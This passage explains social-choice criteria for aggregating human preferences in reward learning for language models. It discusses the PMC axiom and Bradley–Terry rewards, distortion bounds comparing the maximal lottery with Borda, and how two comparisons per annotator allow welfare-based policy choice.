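The two-response case also shows that a rule can satisfy PMC without the sudden jump. Bradley–Terry satisfies PMC there, and its reward changes smoothly, because PMC restricts only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. With two groups and a shared linear reward, a rule could likewise avoid a jump by shrinking θ to zero as the groups approach equal size. But this would also shrink the reward gaps on pairs where both groups agree, so the model would learn almost nothing from those pairs. The objection to PMC is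 therefore strong for a reward that has to generalize across many pairs. It is weaker against Condorcet consistency for a single prompt, where some response has to come first and every rule that can choose either of two responses must switch somewhere.

Another way to judge a rule is by its distortion, which measures how much utility it can lose. Halpern and colleagues consider utilities between 0 and 1 and choices that follow a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness s. When s is large and each annotator supplies one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about s/2 on some population. A maximal lottery achieves this bound, while Borda's worst-case distortion is at least about s, twice as much. This comparison favors the majority-based maximal lottery without assuming that following majorities is good in itself, although a worst case may be as unrepresentative as any counterexample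 to an axiom.

Average utility isn't the only reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first. Developers can't tell which response is which from one comparison per annotator, because people who are indifferent and people who are evenly and strongly divided both split 50 to 50, so no axiom about pairwise votes can distinguish them. Under mild assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then choose a policy for whichever measure of welfare they are prepared to defend.
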